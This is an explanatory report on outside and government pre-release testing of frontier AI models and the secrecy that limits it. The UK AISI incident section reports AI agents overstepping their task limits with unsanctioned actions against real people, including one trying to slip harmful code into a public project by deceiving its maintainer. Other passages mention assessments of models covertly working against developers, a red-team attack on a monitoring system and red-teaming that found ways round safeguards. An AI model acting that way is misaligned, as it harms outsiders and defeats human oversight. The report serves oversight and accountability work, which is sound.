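Anthropic could have vetoed the first report, which appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company also had the right to redact any part of it. The reviewers began their work before the new terms and relied solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The veto did no visible harm here, but readers know that only because METR was able to publish the review.

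The other two reports appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider power than it has over METR's embedded team. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

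METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and the report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

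Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

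This is a reasonable argument for some of the redactions, but the company's commercial interest and the safety interest both favor redaction here, and outsiders can't tell which one explains it. METR did keep the freedom to publish disagreements that a company with a veto could have blocked. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

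### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already let outsiders in for short periods. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI first gave them two days and later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones. METR focused on events between 7 and 13 July. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to fix the problem, or earlier incidents in training. In a later project, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents.

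The agreements of 16 November went further. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets common protocols for scoping, secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but the four assessors have different tasks and access. Only two of them, METR and Transluce, are nonprofits.

**Apollo Research** will use its four months at OpenAI to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. In the first stage, Apollo can examine selected models and checkpoints (copies saved during training), relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged. It will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one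 on the other three claims.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or involves intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to redact material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo's terms, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, also bar it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells an assessor that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can look for logs that prove it or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If Apollo finds no proof and OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it may not publish the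 engineer's account as a finding.

The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or an out-of-date rumour. But whenever the assessors ask for an attestation, the company learns what they have heard and may be able to guess who told them. OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR's condition of private interviews was meant for this situation.

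**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. METR sets its own priorities and can test checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts and see what the monitoring systems flagged. A second, broader assessment of the monitoring systems still depends on an agreement about its scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the first assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed.

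**Transluce** has published the most detailed terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment, starting in early December, of the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can use a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside OpenAI. They can request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publicly report its requests and any refusals.

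Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The public report also can't include results on internal-only models. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment, but Transluce takes no payment.

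**Goodfire** will examine models' internal workings during training and help correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. To thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work and is hard to see as oversight.

| Arrangement | Access | Main limits on access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Early versions, in the case of GPT-4 | No fine-tuning or final version of GPT-4 | Non-disclosure agreements, with no right to disclose findings |
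| OpenAI's testing contracts, November 2025 | Early checkpoints, with safeguards-off versions and chains of thought for some tests | Deeper access only where the test requires it | OpenAI's written approval, with exceptions in some contracts |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Best internal models, chains of thought and internal information | Companies could leave silently | Companies approved non-public evidence but not the report |
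| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Agreed topic only | Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | Less than employee-level access | No approval needed, redactions open to public challenge |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Employee-level access for six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto, narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly |
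| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and monitoring records | Pre-approved employees, and OpenAI may withhold information on three grounds | Redactions, plus attestation for what employees say |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints and records from one training run | That run only in the first phase | OpenAI's common publication protocol |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI approves staff and requests for more access | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |
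| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internal workings of models during training | Work on monitoring, debugging and alignment | Some findings published, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

In its first phase, OpenAI did not give assessors the employee-level access that Anthropic did. Transluce, one of the assessors, writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

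Anthropic's September description of embedded evaluation is a more exact standard for judging OpenAI's projects. OpenAI's assessors will see models in training, and some can speak to staff, within limits. They have much less opportunity to follow release decisions. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was a central purpose of embedding people.

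Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was happening, given Altman's public commitment, and "nobody had a good answer". The published terms support his account, though he may have reason to resent the company.

OpenAI defends these terms as only a start. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told Boise State Public Radio that no standards existed for embedded evaluations, and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. She added that assessors could ask to speak to people outside the approved list. The company also says the programme supports its commitments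 under the White House accord, which called for independent assessment but not employee-level access.

A cautious first phase is understandable after a summer of security failures, and OpenAI admitted the four outside groups voluntarily. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because a month earlier Anthropic gave METR much broader access despite the same lack of standards. But Anthropic gave that access only to METR, which had not yet published anything under the new terms by early November. OpenAI's assessors may eventually tell the public more about particular questions, such as whether a large training run taught a model to deceive.

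Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects more broadly that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what is investigated, or let it set different terms for each assessor. Anthropic's programme also falls short of that standard, because Anthropic chooses its evaluators and assigns them to tiers. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI, which controls more of what the assessors see and whom they meet.

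OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and include information on how test results affect release decisions, which would bring it closer to what Altman promised. They have not yet settled the details.

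## What difference do security clearances and secure facilities make?

Even employee-level access shows a tester only what the developer knows. Governments know things about weapons, cyber operations and hostile states that AI companies don't, and they classify much of it. To use classified knowledge in a test, the people who write the questions and mark the answers need security clearances, and they have to work in rooms and on computers that the government has approved for secret material. A clearance doesn't give someone access to all classified information, because officials also require a specific reason for each person to see each secret.

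### What cleared testers can do

Public writing about weapons has gaps and mistakes. If a model confidently describes a difficult step in making a chemical weapon, a chemist who has read only the open literature may be unable to tell whether it would work, but a cleared government scientist who knows how past weapons programmes failed might. The scientist may find that an alarming answer is useless, or that one that looks unremarkable solves a problem that held back a real programme. Cleared testers can also write questions about the steps that have stopped people in practice, and base cyber tests on attacks that intelligence agencies have seen but not made public.

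CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings. Much of the specialist knowledge comes from TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency taskforce that the US institute set up in November 2024. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) lists the NSA among the founding members, along with the Defense Department's AI office and the Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. According to MeriTalk, the taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. More than 10 agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST.

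No nonprofit could assemble that range of expertise, but it is hard to say what the taskforce has done with it. CAISI's May 2026 announcement doesn't name any model the centre has tested in a classified facility, and it gives no thresholds or results.

The NSA is no more open. Defense One (2026) reported in August that Kosiba, an NSA official, had spoken of many conversations with the companies that build the most capable models. He didn't name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One adds that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or testing the security of classified networks. Only some of these would help anyone assess a model before its release.

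When British ministers renamed UK AISI in February 2025, they said it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Because the Centre investigates real attacks, it can tell testers whether a model's hacking technique is new or already used by criminals.

### A test with a secret pass mark

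Classified knowledge restricts what testers can say about their results. If they tell a developer that a model's answer was correct, they may confirm a secret. The developer may therefore need cleared staff to learn what to fix. The US government treats nuclear weapon design information as classified from the moment anyone creates it, so a model's correct answer could itself be secret.

Suppose a government institute uses classified records to write 200 questions about making a weapon. Officials count a model as safe if it answers fewer than 65 per cent correctly, and they keep that threshold secret. A new model answers 124 correctly, or 62 per cent, and the institute announces that the model "did not reach the threshold of concern".

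The statement is true, but the public can't tell that the result was close. The institute would have said the same if the pass mark had been 95 per cent. Officials might also have raised the mark from 60 per cent the week before, which would have turned a fail into a pass.

If the 200 questions are a sample of the many the institute could have asked, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The model's true score could easily be above 65 per cent, so the test doesn't establish that it is below that threshold. The cleared testers would know this, but readers of the announcement would not.

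An outside scientist could use textbooks to write a separate test. If the model scored 90 per cent, that wouldn't contradict the government's result, because textbook questions may leave out the hardest steps. Outsiders couldn't tell which test better measured the danger.

The institute has good reasons to keep the questions secret, and some to keep the pass mark secret too. A weapon maker who saw both could learn which knowledge the government considers decisive, and a developer that knew the pass mark could train its model to score just below it. But the institute could safely publish more than the fact that a model passed. It could also give the number of questions, roughly how far the model was from the pass mark, and whether the mark had changed since the last model. A second team with security clearances, such as one from the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists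 proposed as assessors, could also grade the answers independently.

The same difficulty applies to the classified cyber benchmarks under Executive Order 14409.

### How METR keeps secrets without clearances

METR relies on contracts, habits and software to keep developers' secrets. In a post accurate as of 17 February 2026, METR describes six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". Information about unreleased models is among the most restricted. Only the researchers working on a test know which developer supplied the model, what it can do and when the test will take place.

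The researchers with access to the model call it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its maker the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. Only they can run the model or read its output, and they work on a separate, secret copy of METR's testing code. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

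The policy also covers less obvious leaks. A calendar entry can give away a project if it appears on the screen outside a meeting room. Staff shouldn't confirm that they *don't* have access to a model, because people could then work out which ones they do have. The policy warns them about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge.

METR's technical measures include physical login keys, restrictions on which devices can connect, and security tests at least once a year. It has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor examined the design of its security controls as of a particular date. A Type II report would also cover whether the controls worked over several months.

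A government clearance involves a deeper investigation than METR's background and reference checks, and leaking classified material is a crime. A METR employee who leaked a developer's secrets would more likely be fired and sued than prosecuted. The description of METR's precautions also comes from METR itself, and was written before METR staff arrived in Anthropic's offices.

Outsiders can check METR's tests more easily than classified ones, where they can see neither the model nor how it was measured. METR eventually publishes much of its work on methods, tasks and software, so outsiders can criticise how it measures a model even if they can't see the model.

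Confidentiality still limits what METR's staff can say. Under the policy, staff should base comments about developers on public information and avoid blanket claims, such as saying that no company is close to a particular capability. This is sensible, because listeners might infer from such claims what METR has seen. But it means some of the people who know most about unreleased models have to be especially careful in public debate.

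### Which kinds of access create which risks?

Protecting a developer's secrets takes more than choosing trustworthy people. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), sets out an "Access–Risk Matrix" of what could go wrong when outsiders test a closed model. The paper draws on three workshops and individual consultations, involving 39 experts in all.

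The matrix rates a risk as high if the type of access is a main way of carrying out the attack and the attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier. The ratings don't estimate how likely an attack is.

Among the risks, "reconstruction" means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one. "Manipulation" means altering the model, for example by adding a backdoor. "Weaponisation" means using the model's abilities to cause real harm, and "lingering access" means an account still works after the test ends.

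| What the tester can use | Risks rated high | Risks rated medium |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model and its answers | Jailbreaks | Theft, weaponisation, stolen logins, lingering access |
| The model's internals, read only | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, weaponisation, stolen logins |
| The model's internals, with power to change them | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, lingering access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen logins |
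| Configuration, such as standing instructions | None | Jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen logins, lingering access |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, stolen logins |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, stolen logins |
| Tools and systems connected to the model | Lingering access | Jailbreaks |
| The computers that run the model | Stolen logins, lingering access | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure |

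The ability to change a model carries the most risk overall, but testers need it for fine-tuning. Asking the model questions is among the safest kinds of access, though its theft risk is still rated medium because someone who asks enough questions can use the answers to train an imitation.

Clearances address only some of the security risks of pre-release access. Vetting may keep out a spy or a dishonest employee, but it doesn't stop a thief from using an honest employee's password or ensure that accounts are closed when a project ends. For those problems, Hurel and colleagues recommend physical login keys and accounts that expire automatically. They also suggest that evaluators pass a security assessment before getting access.

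Approved users can lose control of a model too. The paper cites LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023 without adequate protection. The full model, including its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), ended up on a public file-sharing network.

The ratings are expert judgements, and the paper calls them indicative. Google supported the project and, like other developers, has an interest in how people see the risks of outside access. The paper also leaves out access by government regulators, so it can't show whether a state institute would be safer than a nonprofit.

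### UK AISI's July 2026 incident

UK AISI's experience in July 2026 is evidence against assuming that a state body, with intelligence agencies to advise it, is the safer place to send a dangerous model.

UK AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents attack them. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

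Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't give a reliable rate for either model, because a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. UK AISI was also unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

The institute had created the conditions for this itself. It gave the agents open internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. The legal news service Out-Law reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, faulty instructions also led them to believe that they couldn't solve the task without breaking its limits. But this doesn't fully explain their behavior, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where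 they had everything they needed.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team didn't notice it until 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. UK AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Muncaster (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, warning that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

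UK AISI announced three changes. It will restrict internet access in its simulated networks more precisely and require testers to justify granting any. It is adding live monitoring that can block an agent's actions. It will also design tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task, with extra checks that the task has a legitimate solution. The institute also began checking past tests for similar behaviour and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

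Clearances would not have prevented any of this, because the staff did not betray anyone's trust. No agent broke into UK AISI's other systems, and the institute mentioned no leak of the developers' secrets. The failure was in controlling what the models did to outsiders. A classified facility cut off from the internet would have blocked these actions, but the testers would have learned less about what an attacker with internet access could do.

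One incident can't show that government institutes are worse custodians than nonprofits. OpenAI and Anthropic, which knew the models best, had also lost control of agents during tests. UK AISI published its account about a week after the discovery, in enough detail for other testers to learn from its mistakes. If the same thing had happened in a classified test, officials would first have had to decide how much they could reveal.

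### Testing without sharing secrets

Even with clearances and confidentiality agreements, one side hands over its secrets and trusts the other to keep them. In August 2026, Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, reported on a "double-blind" test designed to avoid this.

Testers also need to keep their test questions secret. If they test a model through the developer's ordinary service, the developer can see the questions. The questions could then end up in training data, by accident or on purpose, and later models might score well because they were trained on the test. Testers could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but developers rarely give outsiders the weights.

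*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to bring the model and the questions together in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip uses a secret number from the factory to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint before they send anything in.

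Each side then submits its code for the other to approve. Either can hide the parts that contain trade secrets, as long as the hidden code uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The developer loads the model and the tester loads the questions. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

UK AISI and Anthropic took part in a small trial of the idea in 2024, using the old model GPT-2 and five rows of data. The 2026 pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial Google model, and private questions about topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed these questions before, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined provided the software that managed the exchange and describes the project in *PySyft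 used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The pilot didn't fully implement its design. Some of Google's code remained proprietary because replacing it would have taken too much work, so AVERI could neither inspect all of it nor confine it all to the agreed functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code to confirm that the fingerprint matched, because each build depends on private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the report that was supposed to prove what the enclave was running.

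These gaps matter more because Google was the cloud provider, owned the model and helped to verify the enclave. An enclave's protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't conspire against its users, so AVERI had to place considerable trust in the company it was testing. The fingerprint identifies software but doesn't by itself prove that Google loaded the weights of the model it sells.

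According to the newsletter MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score, so the public did not learn how the model performed either. Encryption can keep a tester's questions private, but the tester still needs the developer's agreement to publish the answers.

The model had been on sale for about a year, so this wasn't pre-release access. The model was also small enough to run on a single chip. Larger models would need many linked enclaves, which Trask and colleagues call the next milestone. They put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle.

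In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe double-blind evaluation as especially valuable for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. CAISI could in principle put classified questions to an unreleased model without showing them to the developer or taking possession of the weights. Officials would first have to approve the enclave where the test runs for classified material, and the public would still not see the questions or the pass mark.

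## How much do the government institutes tell the public?

In late 2024, UK AISI and its US counterpart published results from joint tests of two named American models. Their report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 19 November, and their report on OpenAI's o1 came out on 18 December, 13 days after the model's launch. The o1 report came too late for outsiders to use in arguing about the launch, but readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's summary.

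By November 2026 UK AISI was still publishing results on named models, and CAISI had stopped. These are the main examples:

| Period | UK AISI | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | The same joint reports |
| 2025 | Alignment tests of three Claude models, and a report on trends across two years of tests | Evaluation of DeepSeek models |
| January to May 2026 | Cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
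| June to November 2026 | Cyber test of Kimi K3, incident report, simulations with GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 test, jointly with UK AISI |

UK AISI lists about 40 blog posts from February to October 2026. Only four name a particular model in the title: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of the rest describe methods, free software, partnerships or research on AI in general, though some give results for several models at once. Readers can find plenty about how the institute measures cyber skills, but often nothing about whether it tested a particular model before launch.

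CAISI's record was thinner even before it stopped. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, defended the centre's public work in June 2026. The footnotes to the *CAISI Letter* (2026), from his office, cite two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dated 30 September 2025 and 1 May 2026. These are not a full list, and Budd had reason to choose them because he was arguing that CAISI helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. But Kimi K3 is also Chinese, and the US institute's two joint reports on unreleased American models date from before it became CAISI.

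CAISI needed no developer's permission to test the downloadable DeepSeek models, and it had no American company's secrets to protect when it published its results. Its pre-release access to American models has produced much less public information. Funding may explain part of the difference between CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

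Developers' system cards reveal some of what the institutes don't publish, but again more for Britain than for the United States. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing worth listing, or may have reported through channels the companies could not mention.

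### The halt to CAISI's reports

In early June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said that the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and that the halt would apply while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed the week before (the article also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, but she did not explain the halt.

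The reason officials gave could plausibly explain a short pause. The order set up a classified benchmarking process, and officials may have wanted to decide which results were secret before CAISI released any more. But the administration finished the framework by 1 August, and CAISI was still not publishing in November. Either officials think the order has not been fully carried out, or their reason no longer explains the halt.

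Officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Journal reported. The Commerce Department gave no explanation, according to Transformer. Copies survive elsewhere, so the removal did little to keep the agreements secret, but it shows that officials wanted to limit the publication of more than technical findings.

Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it continued to evaluate the most capable models and do research. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's order took Fable and Mythos offline in June. The public could no longer read the results of these tests, which it funded.

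There was at least one exception. In July, UK AISI published the joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, in which the two institutes found that the model trailed the leading closed American models. American officials may have approved its publication, or the instruction may not have covered work that the British released. The finding was also favorable to the American industry and unlikely to upset an American developer.

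Politicians from both parties objected to the halt. Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and that CAISI and the NSA could work side by side. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press.

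In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators asked more broadly how the administration decides when to restrict access to advanced models (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That format is sensible because it would stop officials from withholding a whole answer when only part of it was secret. Two months later, Democrats were still pressing for the text of the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

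When the Associated Press asked about CAISI in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions. By then the centre had no permanent leader, and its staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Congress may soon push harder for answers. Democrats won both chambers that month, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs promising to investigate AI companies. From January, those chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony.

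The US government had held back AI test results before. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems, including Meta's Llama, in an exercise run by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the finished report, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies on an investigation by WIRED. Sources said NIST wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, and a former employee said publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. This account rests on anonymous sources, and the Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

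### Britain's refusal to give a "running commentary"

On 2 January 2026 a parliamentarian asked the British government whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let UK AISI test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3.

Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the department that houses UK AISI, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He added that UK AISI "aims to publish results" where those sensitivities allow.

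That second statement summarizes the institute's publication policy, and it commits the institute to very little. Narayan did not say who decides whether publication is possible, how long it should take, or whether the institute will disclose that it has withheld something. A developer's objection or a minister's wish to stay on good terms with a company could both count as commercial sensitivities.

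The minister, Narayan, was also less open than the institute itself. On 26 November 2025, UK AISI published a post about its alignment tests of three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. Seven weeks later, Narayan would not tell Parliament whether the institute had had early access to Anthropic's latest model, though the minister could have answered that part of the question by pointing to the post.

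UK AISI gives the British public substantive technical findings, but only on the models it chooses to write about. If there is no report on a model, the developer may have refused access, the institute may have been too busy to test it, or it may have found something it could not publish. A list of tested models, released after each launch, would distinguish the last case from the other two. It would also reveal gaps such as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic kept out of UK AISI's pre-release tests in September 2026.

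### What freedom-of-information law can extract

Both institutes are part of government departments, so the public has a legal right to request their records. However, each country's laws contain exemptions that cover most of what a pre-release test involves.

In the United States, four exemptions to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) are especially relevant:

- **Exemption 1** protects information that officials have properly classified for national defence or foreign policy reasons.
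- **Exemption 3** protects information that another statute requires the government to withhold.
- **Exemption 4** protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2019, a company usually doesn't need to show that disclosure would cause it serious competitive harm.
- **Exemption 5** protects privileged material, such as legal advice and officials' discussions before a decision.

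Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the pre-release framework shows that secrecy can extend to unclassified material. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not classified benchmarks or thresholds. It quotes a White House official who accepted in August that the framework was unclassified but said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had reported that the White House intended to share details only with participating companies.

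In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The government answered on 30 October, 12 weeks after the original request. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all, saying it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and the index that came with it, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal.

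| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming cleared "trusted partners", June to September 2026 | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's use of Exemption 1 to withhold the framework is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps the official was wrong, or only part of the document is classified, or it was classified later. A judge could ask the government to explain, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November. The case for withholding the messages about trusted partners is easier to understand. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists, and a company might not want competitors to know who its customers are.

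The lawsuit still revealed the framework's title, date and length, which is seven pages, too short for a very detailed procedure. The first message about trusted partners listed in the index is dated 25 June, more than a month before the framework, so officials were clearing organisations for early access before they had finished writing the rules. When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the programme, the government pointed only to the draft executive order, which it won't release.

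Delays also make FOIA less useful. Protect Democracy argued that the records would lose value within weeks, because each new model could go through the secret process before anyone had seen the rules. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied in August that it lacked the resources to answer within 20 days. Even a complete win in court may not produce the records until several more models have launched.

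Protect Democracy did not sue NIST, so the case won't settle whether CAISI must release its own evaluation reports. The Commerce Department could invoke Exemption 4 for a developer's technical data and Exemption 1 for anything classified. Exemption 5 might be weaker against a finished evaluation, since it protects officials' deliberations better than it protects facts. A requester might therefore get a heavily redacted report, but a developer that shared data on a promise of secrecy would have good grounds to object.

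Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 offers requesters a slightly better position in principle. Suppose somebody asks the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for UK AISI's full report on an unreleased model. The department would normally have 20 working days to reply, and could consider several exemptions:

- **Section 23** covers information that came from the security and intelligence agencies or relates to them. It is absolute, so the department need not consider the public interest. It could cover advice from GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre.
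- **Section 24** covers other information where secrecy is necessary for national security.
- **Section 41** covers information that someone gave the department in confidence, such as a developer's description of its safeguards.
- **Section 43** covers trade secrets and information that would be likely to harm commercial interests.
- **Section 22A** covers research that is still under way and due for publication, if disclosure would harm the work or the people involved.

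Under sections 22A, 24 and 43, the department must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy is stronger. A requester could argue that millions of people use the model and should know how its safeguards performed. Section 41 should also be difficult to apply to results that UK AISI produced itself, because it covers only information obtained from someone else. However, the model's answers and the developer's documents may be hard to separate from those results.

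The department can sometimes refuse even to confirm that it holds a report, which would give the requester much the same answer as Narayan gave Parliament. A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner without going to court, which is cheaper than an American lawsuit but may still take months.

### A government tester that asked nobody's permission

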